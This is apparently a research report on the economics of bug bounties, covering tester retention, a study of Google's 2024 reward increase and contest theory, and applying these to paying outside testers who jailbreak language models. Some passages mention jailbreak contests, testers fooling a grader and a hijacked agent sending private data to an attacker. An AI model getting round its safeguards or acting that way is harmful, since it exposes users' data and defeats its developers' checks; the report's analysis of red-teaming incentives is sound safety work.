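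A company could try to keep testers by paying more, as Google did in 2024. But to keep the expected payoff constant, a tester's total reward after k bounties would have to grow as k^1.85, reaching about 71 times the first bounty by the tenth instead of 25 times. This assumes that higher pay wouldn't change how often testers succeed, and more money won't help a tester who has run out of ideas.

New programmes also draw testers away from existing ones. In the simplest model that Maillart and colleagues fitted, each launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month for each existing programme. Older programmes lost less than young ones, although the researchers had expected them to lose the most. They estimate that the loss falls to zero when a programme is between 16 and 22 months old. Perhaps the people most inclined to move have already left by then.

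### What a fall in reports means

Across the 35 programmes, the rate of reports peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly as time to the power −0.4, so a programme ten times as old would receive reports at about 40% of the earlier rate. Walshe and Simpson found a fairly steady rate after the first surge, but they plotted only six programmes.

Zhao, Grossklags and Liu also found that the number of reports fell in many HackerOne programmes. Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses* presents this as a sign that the companies' security was improving. Results from Maillart and colleagues suggest another explanation, that testers had left for newer programmes. A company can't tell these explanations apart from report counts alone. It also needs to know how many people are still looking for flaws and, ideally, how many hours they spend.

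### Newcomers and regulars

Maillart and colleagues recommend spending money on recruiting new testers rather than keeping those who have already done well. They found that a programme with twice as many testers has about 2.1 times as many bounties. They also argue that one person can find only a limited number of flaws in a programme, although they put the limit at about 40 bounties in one place and 400 in another.

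Other studies also suggest that newcomers are valuable. An earlier study of Wooyun covered 3,254 people and 16,446 flaws, according to Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*. The researchers concluded that the whole community mattered more than a few experts, according to Route Fifty's *More white hats improve security, researchers demonstrate* (2015). In the open-source data, about half of the people who report flaws to Mozilla or Linux in a given year are doing so for the first time.

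Some programmes may attract more testers because they have more flaws to find or pay better, so doubling the number of testers might not double the findings. Ruohonen and Allodi doubt that a bigger crowd would add much on Open Bug Bounty, because the typical member finds so little. They worry more about losing the top contributors.

The payoff curve is also a poor guide to whether a proven tester is worth keeping, because it combines people who stop after one bounty with people who persist. On that curve, only 28% of testers with one bounty go on to a second, but about 84% of those with ten go on to an eleventh. A newcomer deciding how deeply to commit to a programme has a low expected payoff, but the outlook is much better for someone who has already found ten flaws.

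Regular contributors produce most of the results. HackerOne found that its average programme had 16 participants a month, six of them returning. These returning contributors accounted for the great majority of resolved reports and an even larger share of the money. HackerOne benefits when its customers run busy programmes, but independent evidence is consistent with its findings. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that Mozilla's top ten reporters stayed active for a median of more than eight years and took about three years to reach their most productive year.

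A company can't tell in advance which newcomers will persist, so I expect the best policy is to recruit widely and then work hard to keep the few who return.

### What different contributors want

Hata and colleagues described each of the 826 people who had contributed to more than one programme as a mixture of three extreme types. The first type earns a few bounties and stops. The second works almost entirely on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and on Mozilla's products. The third works across many programmes but seldom on Chromium or Mozilla's products. Most active contributors resemble the third type.

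The researchers then surveyed active contributors and received seven replies, three from specialists and four from people who work across programmes. So few answers are closer to anecdotes than to statistics, but they differ sharply.

The specialists typically spent one to seven days on each flaw. They chose a project because they used the product or liked the organisation, and they cared about making it secure as well as about money. One wanted the company to share information in return, not just pay for reports. Another said feeling appreciated mattered more than the amount paid. An organiser can offer such people direct contact with its engineers and updates on the reports they submit.

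People who worked across programmes spent at most half a day on a flaw, and most named bounties as a motive. They need rewards that justify a short search. Long application forms would probably put them off, because an hour of paperwork is a large share of the time they spend on a flaw.

Hata and colleagues did not survey occasional reporters. Someone who will probably report only one flaw has little reason to learn a complicated procedure, so a simple reporting route may matter more to them than a loyalty bonus. In *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), Mozilla says it kept changes to its reporting process small to avoid disrupting experienced researchers, but it now pays only for reports with a simple, reproducible test case. That saves staff time, but an occasional reporter who notices a real flaw and can't build the test case earns nothing.

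Specialists also tend to look for particular kinds of flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that 13 of the 18 people who reported the most Linux flaws each concentrated on one category, such as memory errors. A programme that keeps several excellent testers with the same speciality could still miss whole categories.

### What the work pays

The best-known earnings figures are now old. The security consultancy Trail of Bits published them in 2019 in *On Bounties and Boffins*, using an academic study of 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and Facebook's programme over 45 months. The 7% of people with ten or more findings received 1,622 of the 4,145 bounties, or 39%. The top 1% averaged $34,255 a year on Facebook (seven people) and $16,544 on HackerOne (six people).

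These averages probably understate what some of the leaders could earn. They spread each person's income over the whole period, so someone active for half of it earned twice the stated rate while working. The study also couldn't match people between the two datasets, and some may have earned money from both. One Facebook participant made $183,000 in 21 months, or about $104,000 a year. Trail of Bits sells security reviews and argues in the same post for hiring consultants, so it has a commercial reason to stress how little bounties pay.

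Walshe and Simpson's data allow a rough estimate of what HackerOne's top users had earned by early 2019. The platform's 25 largest customers had paid $11.9 million for just over 19,000 flaws, or about $630 each. At that rate, the top 100 users would have earned about $255,000 each. That is about $51,000 a year over the five years since the platform's launch, close to the $51,708 Walshe and Simpson give as a London software engineer's average salary. Many of the 100 must have earned less, because the top five pull up the average. Six people had passed $1 million in lifetime rewards, according to HackerOne's *Hacker Powered Security Report 2019* (2019).

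The total paid in bounties limits how many people can make a living from them. HackerOne's cumulative payments reached $100 million in May 2020, about half of it paid in the preceding year. Divided evenly, $50 million would have paid fewer than 1,000 people a London engineer's salary. The money was far from evenly divided, so probably only a few hundred people could live on HackerOne bounties in an expensive city. More could do so where living costs were lower, and some people had income from other platforms. For nearly everyone else, bounty hunting was a side job, so an AI developer that relies on bounties is mostly competing for people's spare time.

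### What carries over to language models

The main reason for caution in applying these findings to AI models is that fixes to a model are less permanent than fixes to software. A failure may return in the next version or in response to different wording. In software, a tester's payoff can fall because few flaws are left or because the tester has run out of ideas. Language models are much less likely to run out of flaws.

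The top 50 participants in the 2026 Gray Swan contest averaged about 150 successes each, nearly four times the lower of the two limits that Maillart and colleagues give for one person in one programme. But reworded attacks counted separately in that contest, whereas participants in Anthropic's first jailbreak trial looked for universal jailbreaks and nobody found one. How quickly a tester's payoff falls therefore depends partly on what the developer agrees to count as a success.

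Open Bug Bounty may be a better guide to AI testing than a bounty on a single product. Ruohonen and Allodi point out that the web is so large that new flaws need not become harder to find. One person with a good automated tool could therefore keep finding them almost without limit. Similarly, in an AI programme that pays for every successful attack, one tester with a reusable template could produce a disproportionate share of the findings.

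The case for keeping experienced testers may also be stronger in AI. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to publicise major software updates, because these give testers new code to examine. A new model version should attract testers for the same reason, and those who attacked the previous version can start by retrying the attacks that worked. But knowledge of Firefox can stay useful for years, whereas a developer may replace a model before anyone has studied it that long.

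Findings that depend on people's time and alternatives are the most likely to carry over to AI models. Many contributors will probably report one failure and leave, people who work across programmes will follow new opportunities, and few will earn a living. Recruiting people with different skills should also help, since each will try attacks that others overlook. The −0.45 exponent and the rate of decline after launch are much less likely to apply, because both come from products whose owners could remove flaws one at a time. For the same reason, a fall in reports is even weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for a browser.

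## What happened when Google raised its rewards

Google raised its bug bounty rewards in July 2024, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's internal records to study how testers responded. They reported many more of the most valuable flaws but only moderately more flaws overall. Much of the overall increase came from newcomers, a few of them very productive. Because most other things stayed the same, the change is better evidence of the effect of pay than a comparison between programmes, since those that pay more usually also differ in their products, rules and reputation.

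### The new price list

Google has paid outsiders for flaws in its websites and apps since 2010. Before this increase, it had hardly changed the rewards since 2013. TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards* quotes the announcement, in which two Google engineers explained that the company's systems had become more secure and that flaws took much longer to find. The new rewards applied from 11 July. The top reward, for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on Google's servers, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, but other rewards changed by very different proportions.

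| What the flaw allows | Where it is | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on Google's servers | Most sensitive products | $31,337 | $101,010 |
| Unrestricted access to files or a database | Most sensitive products | $13,337 | $75,000 |
| Running code in a user's browser | Most sensitive products | $7,500 | $20,000 |
| Running code in a user's browser | Ordinary Google products | $3,133.70 | $10,000 |
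| Running code in a user's browser | Low-priority products | $100 | $200 |
| Unrestricted access to files or a database | Low-priority products | $1,337 to $5,000 | $1,337 to $5,000 |

The lowest tier changed little, and Wang and colleagues describe it as unchanged. However, Google doubled the tier's smallest rewards to $200 and created a separate, better-paid category for important companies it had acquired.

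Google also began adjusting rewards for the quality of the report. An exceptional report that proposes a repair and analyses the underlying cause earns 1.5 times the listed amount, while a poor report earns half. The most a tester could earn for one flaw was therefore $151,515.

The study covers 957 distinct flaws that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used two Google programmes whose rewards had stayed about the same since 2022. One covers abuse of Google's services and the other covers its open-source software. Together they received reports of 367 flaws from 199 people. Few testers were in both the main and comparison groups.

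### Averages, trends and elasticity

The simplest measure is the change in the monthly average:

ΔY = (flaws in July–December 2024 / 6) − (flaws in January 2023–June 2024 / 18)

The average rose from about 35 flaws a month to about 48, an increase of 12.94, or 37%. The 95% interval for the increase is 3.9 to 22.0 flaws a month, so ordinary monthly variation is unlikely to explain it. But the average would also have risen if reports had already been increasing before July, or if something else had attracted testers that autumn.

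A regression discontinuity deals with the existing trend. It fits one straight line to the months before the increase and another to the months after, then measures the gap between the lines in July 2024:

Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT + ε

Y is the number of flaws in a month. T counts months from July 2024, so June is −1 and August is 1. D is 0 before July and 1 from July onwards. α is the level the old trend would have reached in July, β₀ is the slope of that trend, β₁ is the sudden jump, β₂ is the change in slope, and ε is random variation. If nothing else that affects reports changed in July, β₁ is the immediate effect of the higher rewards.

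The jump for all flaws was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper estimated it at about 13 a month, with an interval from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6. Six months of data after the change is very little for this method. Testers can also take months to find a flaw, so any response to the higher rewards may be gradual. The change in slope would show a gradual response better than a sudden jump would, but it was not significant either.

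The third measure, elasticity, compares the change in findings with the change in pay:

η = percentage change in flaws per month / percentage change in average pay per flaw

In the top tier, Google received 0.33 flaws a month before the increase and 3.33 afterwards, a rise of 900%. Average pay for these flaws rose 124%, from $7,417 to $16,626. Dividing 900 by 124 gives an elasticity of about 7.2.

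| Flaws counted | Elasticity | 95% interval | Extra flaws if average pay doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 | 9% to 45% |
| Exceptional reports | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 | 36% to 539% |
| Top-tier flaws | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 | 220% to 3,244% |

For flaws that reviewers graded as high or critical severity, the elasticity was only 0.24. Some of these flaws may be in products whose rewards hardly rose, because severity describes how bad the attack is and the tier describes how sensitive the product is.

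The figure for all flaws is consistent with a previous study of bounty programmes, which put the median elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2. Agyemang reproduces that study's summary.

### How much the top-tier figure can bear

The top-tier elasticity is based on about six flaws in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. At the old rate, Google could have expected two in those six months, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the 20. The discontinuity was also significant, with a jump of about two flaws a month in the earlier version of the paper.

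The size of the effect is much less certain. The elasticity would have been 5.2 if testers had reported eight top-tier flaws before July 2024 instead of six, and 11.3 if they had reported four. Under the published interval, doubling average pay might yield anywhere from about three times as many top-tier flaws to more than 30 times as many, so a budget based on the middle figure could be badly wrong.

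For exceptional reports, the interval includes both a weak response and a very strong one. It includes 1, so Wang and colleagues can't rule out that the number of these reports grew by a smaller percentage than pay did. The estimate was 2.16 in the earlier version of the paper and is now 1.34, which is another reason not to rely on the exact number.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because Wang and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual flaws instead of testers.

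The change in the price list may also have affected how reviewers classified reports. The top column used to cover products through which an attacker could take over a Google account. It now also covers flaws with "global impact", those affecting a large part of the internet through a Google product. If reviewers began to put such flaws in the top tier only in July, part of the rise came from relabelling, which would produce a sudden jump. Reviewers may also have labelled more reports as exceptional once that label affected pay.

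Average pay per flaw is also an imperfect measure of price, because it depends on what testers find as well as on what the company offers. In the comparison programmes it rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although the price lists stayed about the same. In the top tier, the highest listed reward rose by 222%, much more than the average payment. Dividing the 900% rise in flaws by 222% gives an elasticity of about 4.

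### What the extra flaws cost

By these averages, Google's monthly spending on top-tier flaws rose from about $2,500 to $55,400 and brought in three more flaws a month, at roughly $17,600 for each extra flaw. That seems a modest price when a serious flaw in these products could let an attacker take over users' accounts.

The cost looks much worse when all flaws are counted. A 37% rise in flaws with an elasticity of 0.21 implies that average pay rose by roughly 180%. Google would have spent nearly four times as much for 37% more flaws, and each additional flaw would have cost seven to eight times the old average reward. Most of the money went to flaws that testers would probably have reported anyway. But some of it bought better flaws, so this calculation overstates the waste.

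### Veterans and newcomers

Wang and colleagues used records going back to 2018 to separate veterans, who had reported to the programme before the increase, from newcomers, who first reported after it.

The number of newcomers each month didn't rise noticeably in 2024. Most newcomers never found a valid flaw, and the number who found at least one within six months grew only slightly. But a small group who joined after the increase found far more flaws than earlier newcomers had in their first six months. No single person accounted for the difference, and these newcomers were also good at finding high-value flaws. Google had not finished evaluating some of their reports from early 2025, so they may have been even more productive.

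As a result, newcomers found a larger share of the flaws in the second half of 2024 than in either the previous six months or the second half of 2023. Veterans found fewer flaws in total than before, which is normal because some established testers leave or run out of ideas in any six-month period. Unusually, though, veterans found more top-tier flaws and wrote more exceptional reports. Higher rewards seem to have redirected their effort without increasing their total output.

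Wang and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the productive newcomers, which may all be partly true. Higher rewards may have attracted people with more experience or better tools. The kind of people who would have joined anyway may have worked harder because the rewards were higher. Or skilled testers may have moved to Google from other companies' programmes. The data include nothing about testers' backgrounds or work elsewhere, so they can't be used to separate these explanations.

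Google received the reports of flaws wherever the newcomers came from, so their origin matters much less to Google than to anyone planning to copy it. If they came from rival programmes, part of Google's gain was those programmes' loss, and the effect would shrink if every company raised its rewards together.

### Professional and incidental testers

Wang and colleagues think two kinds of tester would explain the results. Incidental testers come across flaws while using Google's products or look for them as a hobby. The reward has to be large enough to make reproducing and documenting a flaw worthwhile, but raising it further makes little or no difference to them. Professional testers spend a significant part of their time looking for flaws, may rely on the income, and choose between targets and companies partly by what they pay.

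Most participants are incidental testers, which would explain why the number of newcomers stayed flat. Professionals can switch to more sensitive products or to a better-paying programme, which would explain the changes among both veterans and newcomers. Earlier software studies drew a similar distinction between occasional and active contributors, and the addition here is that only professionals respond much to pay.

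The two kinds are an interpretation of the results, though, because Wang and colleagues had no information about the testers' jobs, income or hours. The number of newcomers may also have stayed flat because few people had heard about the increase by December. To check, researchers would need to ask testers how they found each flaw, or follow the same people as rewards change.

### What the study can't settle

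Google's records cover one large, well-known company. Professionals may notice when Google triples its top reward, but a small developer that did the same might attract little attention. The increase also followed 11 years of nearly flat rewards, so a company that already pays well might gain less from a similar rise.

The comparison programmes help only a little in isolating the effect of the higher rewards. Their monthly average rose by 11%, from 14.9 flaws to 16.5, so part of the 37% increase in the main programme could reflect something that affected all of Google's bounties. Wang and colleagues also ran a placebo test, analysing each comparison programme as if it had raised its rewards. Neither showed the same widening gap. With only three programmes, however, the main one would show the largest gap by chance a third of the time, and Wang and colleagues treat the test only as a visual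 check.

In October 2024, Google also moved its cloud products into their own programme, with similar rewards. The main analysis combines the two programmes. When Wang and colleagues removed cloud flaws, which had made up about 40% of the original programme, 500 flaws remained and the overall increase disappeared, but top-tier flaws and exceptional reports still rose. Publicity for the new cloud programme could therefore explain some of the overall growth.

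A grant could explain some of the difference too. In December 2024, Google offered a large grant to a small group of its best testers, which drew their attention away from ordinary bounty work. The study excludes flaws found through grants or at Google's invitation-only hacking events, which are another way of paying top testers. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, four of these events paid about $2.9 million in 2025, roughly a sixth of all Google's rewards that year.

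Wang and colleagues knew of no major changes in rewards at the main competing programmes during the study, but they couldn't check every programme or the brokers who buy flaws for use in attacks. Google also raised rewards for mobile apps and its Chrome browser in 2024 (Google, 2025). Wang and colleagues had no data on how many flaws existed at any time, so they couldn't rule out that a burst of new code had given testers more to find. They also couldn't tell whether Google's own engineers would have found the same flaws without the bounty.

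All six authors list Google Research as an affiliation, three of them alongside a university post. One author, Krzysztof Kotowicz, was also one of the two engineers who announced the increase. Outsiders can't check the analysis against Google's private records. But the paper reports several results that are unfavourable to the programme, including the weak response across all flaws.

### After 2024

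An appendix covers the programme until September 2025. The total number of flaws kept growing, but top-tier flaws and exceptional reports tapered off later in the year. Wang and colleagues suggest that these may have become harder to find after testers had reported so many in late 2024. At the old rate, testers would have taken five years to report the 20 top-tier flaws from those six months. If the higher rewards mainly cleared a backlog, the elasticity describes a temporary surge, and a company would be wrong to expect ten times as many top-tier flaws every year.

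More newcomers joined in 2025, and more of them succeeded. This could be a delayed response to the rewards, or AI tools could have made it easier to start. The comparison programmes can't show which explanation is right, because Google added AI products to the abuse programme in 2025 and reports there also increased.

Across all of Google's programmes, payments also grew much faster than the number of people paid. According to heise online's *Google*, the company paid 660 people a total of $11.8 million in 2024 and 747 people $17.1 million in 2025. Total payments rose by 45% and the number of people by 13%, so the average per person went from about $17,900 to $22,900. The 2024 reward increase is only one of several changes behind these totals.

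Wang and colleagues deliberately ended their main analysis in 2024, before powerful AI tools for finding flaws became common, and the conditions they studied no longer exist. Markovic (2026) writes in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the open-source programme, one of their two comparison groups, stopped accepting reports of product flaws on 1 October 2026 after a surge of mostly invalid automated submissions. SecurityWeek reports that Google also cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their former level that year. A company that already has more reports than it can check has less reason to pay for more, unless it can direct the money at flaws that the tools miss.

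### Using the result in model testing

The contrast between top-tier flaws and all flaws is the most useful finding for an AI developer. Raising every reward would mostly mean paying more for reports that would have arrived anyway. A developer would probably do better to keep ordinary rewards steady and sharply raise those for the failures it most needs to know about, such as a hijacked agent that sends private data to an attacker. The elasticities are too uncertain and too specific to Google to use in setting an AI programme's budget.

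This approach depends on recognising a top-tier failure. Google's tiers depend mainly on which product contains the flaw, and it can list its sensitive products in advance. The seriousness of a jailbreak is harder to judge. A larger top reward also makes it more profitable to fool the grader, as some testers did in Anthropic's first jailbreak trial. A developer should therefore test its grading before it raises the reward.

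If the division between professional and incidental testers also applies to AI, tripling rewards would probably not bring many more reports from users who happen to notice a chatbot revealing someone else's data. Higher rewards are more likely to influence people who already attack models regularly. Many of them can move between developers, and OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026, so a developer that raises rewards after that may attract fewer newcomers than Google did.

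A developer that raises its rewards will also find it hard to tell whether the change worked. Suppose it usually receives three serious findings every six months, and the increase doubles the underlying rate to six. It still has a 15% chance of receiving three or fewer in the next six months. If the increase has no effect, it has an 8% chance of receiving six or more. The developer could create its own comparison group by raising rewards for some kinds of failure before others, provided that testers do not switch to the better-paid kinds.

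## What economic theory predicts about bounties, prizes and fees

A developer can use economic theory to work out who has a reason to respond to a higher reward, even if it can't measure how testers actually respond. Economists have built models of contests, research prizes and bug bounties in which people weigh their expected earnings against the value of their time. The models help explain why a few people do most of the work, but they differ on how to divide the money, and researchers have checked only some of their predictions.

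### Who has a reason to take part

A tester who cares only about money joins a bounty programme if

chance of earning the bounty × bounty ≥ cost of the time

Suppose a search takes 20 hours and the tester could earn $75 an hour elsewhere, so the search costs the tester $1,500 in lost earnings. An expert with a 5% chance of success needs a bounty of at least $30,000 to break even, because 5% of $30,000 is $1,500. A novice with a 0.2% chance needs at least $750,000.

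If the developer raises the bounty from $25,000 to $35,000, the expert's expected earnings rise from $1,250 to $1,750, which makes the search worthwhile. The novice's rise from $50 to $70, or $3.50 an hour, which is still too little. With ten such experts and a thousand such novices, the developer would gain ten testers, all experts. This fits what happened at Google, where higher rewards attracted only a few newcomers, but very productive ones.

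Both figures are higher for people who dislike risk. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is equally valuable to them. On that assumption, an expert with $50,000 in savings would need a bounty of about $40,000 to give up $1,500 of ordinary paid work. The novice would need more than $100 billion, so no real bounty would be enough. Novices still enter bounty programmes, perhaps because they enjoy the work, want practice or recognition, or overestimate their chances. In the models, enjoyment and recognition usually count as a lower cost of taking part.

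### What duplicates do to the odds

The calculation so far ignores rivals. Suppose n people look for the same flaw, each finds it with probability p, and only the first to report it earns the bounty. The chance that somebody finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Everyone is equally likely to be first, so each person's chance of earning the bounty is

(1 − (1 − p)^n) / n

For p = 0.1 and a search that costs $1,500:

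| Testers | Each tester's chance of earning the bounty | Bounty that covers their time | Chance that somebody finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $15,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 6.5% | $23,000 | 65% |
| 50 | 2.0% | $75,000 | 99.5% |

Among 50 testers, five would find the flaw on average, and four of those five would earn nothing. The developer would almost certainly hear about the flaw, but each tester would need a bounty five times as large as a lone tester would.

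The formula covers a single flaw. Testers duplicate each other's findings less often when there are many flaws to find, or when a developer accepts reworded attacks on a language model as new.

### The limits of a large crowd

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, use the same reasoning to model who searches. A sponsor invites n people to look for one thing, such as a software flaw, and offers one prize. Each person knows their own cost but not anyone else's, and decides only whether to search. Everyone who searches succeeds with probability q. In equilibrium, people search if their cost is below a cut-off, c*, at which the expected prize just covers the cost:

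c* = prize × (1 − (1 − qF)^n) / (nF)

F is the share of people whose costs are below the cut-off. The formula is the duplicate formula adjusted for invited people who don't take part.

Each extra invitation adds a possible searcher but also lowers the cut-off, because everyone expects more competition. Sometimes the second effect is larger. In one example, where most people have high costs, the chance of success falls from 31.1% with two people to 29.2% with four before it begins to rise. The loss is small, and under mild conditions it doesn't occur when the flaw is hard enough to find, so it should matter little for a well-defended AI model.

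More importantly, even an unlimited crowd can fail. As the crowd grows, only people with the lowest costs keep searching, and their number levels off. If there were no shortage of experts like the one above, each with a cost of $1,500 and a 5% chance of success, a $60,000 bounty, twice what a lone expert needs, would attract about 32 searchers and give an 80% chance of success. A $90,000 bounty would attract about 56 and give a 94% chance. Nobody else would join, because competition would have pushed each searcher's expected earnings down to the $1,500 cost of searching.

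The exception is people who would search for almost no pay, out of interest or for their reputation. If a large crowd includes people willing to search for any reward, however small, or for none, the chance of success approaches 100%. A developer that makes the work enjoyable might therefore gain more than the cash value of doing so.

Gersbach and colleagues also derive the best bounty for a very large crowd of testers. If finding the flaw is worth $1 million to the developer, the expert's figures imply a bounty of about $108,000 and a 97% chance of success. A larger bounty would mostly pay for duplicate searches. The supply of capable testers is limited in practice, so these figures are best read as illustrations.

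### Open or invited entry

Whether to restrict entry depends on what the sponsor wants from the testers. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) shows that a sponsor who wants the greatest effort from any one person should shortlist two contestants and give the winner the whole prize. A sponsor who wants the most total effort should shortlist more people, but never more than about 32% of the candidates when the field is large.

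Those results concern effort, but a developer looking for unknown failures also needs a variety of approaches. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, argue that a larger field of contestants can be worthwhile even if each works less, because their solutions are more varied. They note that a research department would prefer 100 bad ideas and one outstanding idea to 101 good ones. Körpeoğlu and Cho, in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, corrected part of the theory by showing that some highly expert contestants may work harder as the field grows. Both points favour open entry when nobody knows what a successful attack will look like.

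*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) adds malicious hackers to the model. Expert testers can find both severe and minor flaws, non-experts find only minor ones, and malicious hackers look only for severe ones. Experts and hackers therefore compete to find severe flaws first. A higher bounty makes the experts search harder, which reduces the chance that a hacker finds a severe flaw before they do.

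In this model, the best bounty for a severe flaw rises with the damage an attack would do and with what the attacker would gain. It falls by 50 cents for every dollar's worth of reputation the finder earns, so public credit can replace some of the cash. A company running a private programme does best to invite about half as many experts as there are attackers, because inviting more would lower each expert's chance of winning and therefore their effort.

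This theory is hard to apply to AI mainly because it assumes that whoever finds a flaw first determines whether it can be exploited. Jailbreaks are so hard to repair that an attacker may lose little by finding one after a tester does. The advice about recognition seems more likely to apply to AI than the bounty formula or the number of invitations.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) extends the model to rules that make reporting harder, such as deposits or compulsory demonstrations. Attackers never report anything, so the rules burden only testers. In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of experts from about 26 to 9. The company benefits only if its savings on triage and bounties exceed the extra damage from attacks.

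A platform that tracked success per tester could also easily miss the harm, because each remaining expert's chance of winning rises from 1.7% to 2.3% while the total amount of searching falls. However, the model includes no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of such rules, which is to deter them.

### One large prize or several

In a contest, everyone makes an effort, but only some people win anything. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, ask how a sponsor should divide a fixed sum to get the most total effort. In their model, contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', and the person who makes the most effort wins the largest prize. If each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last, the whole sum should go to one winner. If extra effort gets steadily harder, several prizes may be better.

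This is because strong and weak contestants respond differently. The table applies the paper's formulas to three contestants competing for prizes totaling 1. Each contestant has a constant cost per unit of effort, which varies between contestants from 0.5 to 1.

| Contestant | Cost per unit of effort | Effort with one prize of 1 | Effort with two prizes of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest possible | 0.50 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
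| Middling | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Weak | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Average of all possible contestants | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

With a single prize, the weak contestant almost gives up. A second prize gives weak and middling contestants a realistic chance of winning something, but the strongest contestant tries less hard because coming second is less bad. Here the effort lost from the strongest contestant outweighs the effort gained from the others. If the cost of effort instead grows with the square of effort, the best split of the prize money is about 63% for first place and 37% for second. Testers who work in the evenings after another job probably find each extra hour harder to spare than the last, which favours several prizes in a long contest.

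The best way to divide prize money also depends on luck and on how contestants feel about losing. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) finds that having fewer winners increases effort when luck follows a bell curve, but having more winners may be better when extreme luck is common. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) shows that if contestants moderately dislike losing and each extra bit of effort is harder than the last, the sponsor should pay everyone except the last-placed contestant the same amount. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) finds that when luck matters little, a sponsor who wants the most effort should set a performance threshold and award prizes at random among those who pass it, but should give the prizes to the best performers when luck matters more.

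The best way to split prize money changes again if people choose only whether to take part. In the crowdsearch model, a single prize attracts the most searchers, because a second prize pays out only when two people find the same thing. In *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014), where people know how good their entry will be before they decide whether to enter, the best contest pays equal prizes to a top group and nothing to the rest. Because the best split depends on these assumptions, a developer can't choose how to divide leaderboard prizes from theory alone. It also needs to know whether it is short of people, hours of work or excellent attacks.

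### Extra prizes for being first or different

A prize for the first success against an unbeaten model works much like a bounty. It mainly motivates people with a realistic chance of winning, and it gives them a reason to submit an attack at once instead of saving it. Once someone claims the prize, it no longer motivates anyone, so a contest that relies on such prizes has to keep adding new targets. Such a contest also favours people who are free when each target opens.

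Prizes can also be used to encourage variety. Letina and Schmutzler (2019) point out in *Inducing Variety* that when nobody knows which approach will work best, it helps to have people try several. Testers may not do this on their own. Suppose two testers can each use method A, which has a 30% chance of working, or method B, which has a 10% chance. If a method works, it works for everyone who uses it. The prize is $10,000, and the testers split it if both succeed.

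If both testers use method A, each expects to earn $1,500, and the developer has a 30% chance of learning about a flaw. If one tester switched to method B, the developer's chance would rise to 37%, but that tester would expect only $850. A $6,500 bonus for a success with B would make up the difference and cost the developer $650 on average. The bonus only works if the developer can tell a different method from a reworded version of the same one, which is hard with language models.

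### Planting flaws on purpose

Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, propose that a software company plant a flaw in its own product and pay whoever finds it, even though the company learns nothing from that discovery. Testers know that the planted flaw exists, and the company can make it easy to find, so a dollar promised for it attracts more searchers than a dollar promised for an unintended flaw, which may not exist.

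In one numerical example, there is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists, and each person who searches has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. Finding the flaw is worth 2 to the company, which has a budget of 0.5. It invites two people, whose search costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Without a planted flaw, people search if their cost is below 0.12, and the company's expected gain is 0.088. If the company moves 0.214 of the budget to a planted flaw that every searcher finds, the cut-off rises to 0.22 and the expected gain rises by about a quarter, to 0.111.

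One planted flaw is enough to get the whole benefit. Planting a flaw helps most when real flaws are valuable and likely to exist, or when the budget is small. If nobody finds the planted flaw, the company may have to prove that it was there. It could do this by giving testers an encrypted copy of the altered code at the start and the key at the end.

The weak point is the assumption that everyone who searches has a chance of finding each flaw, planted or real. Someone looking for easy money might stop after finding the planted one. Gersbach and colleagues suggest other uses for planted flaws that depend less on this assumption. A company could prioritize reports from people who also found the planted flaw, or use it to estimate how many people are searching.

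Planting a flaw would help the developer of a language model interpret a month without reports. Suppose earlier trials showed that a tester who searches properly has a 10% chance of finding the planted flaw. If 29 testers had searched properly, there would be a 95% chance that at least one had found it. If nobody reports it, the developer should doubt that as many as 29 did.

The problem is where to put the flaw. Training a model to give in to a particular attack could weaken it in other ways, and the developer might not be able to remove the weakness afterwards. Planting the flaw in the software around the model would be safer. For example, the developer could give an agent in a test account access to a dummy file that it should not be able to open. This would show whether testers were examining the agent's permissions but not whether they were looking for jailbreaks. A developer could also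 plant a weakness in a separate copy of the model for invited testers, but that would reveal nothing about searches of the public product.

### A bounty, a fee or both

The same reasoning applies to payment arrangements. Suppose a developer can spend at most $60,000, and every available expert has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw in a search that costs them $1,500. The developer could offer a $60,000 bounty, hire 40 experts at $1,500 each, or guarantee each expert $750 and give the rest of the $60,000 to the first one to find the flaw. Assume for now that experts care only about average pay and work equally hard under each arrangement.

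| | Bounty | Fee plus bonus | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who join if the flaw certainly exists | 32 | 36 | 40 |
| Chance that they find it | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Experts who join if there is a 50% chance that it exists | 1 | 18 | 40 |
| Chance that they find it if it exists | 5% | 60% | 87% |
| Chance that it exists if they find nothing | 49% | 28% | 11% |
| Cost to the developer if they find nothing, in the 50% case | $0 | $13,500 | $60,000 |

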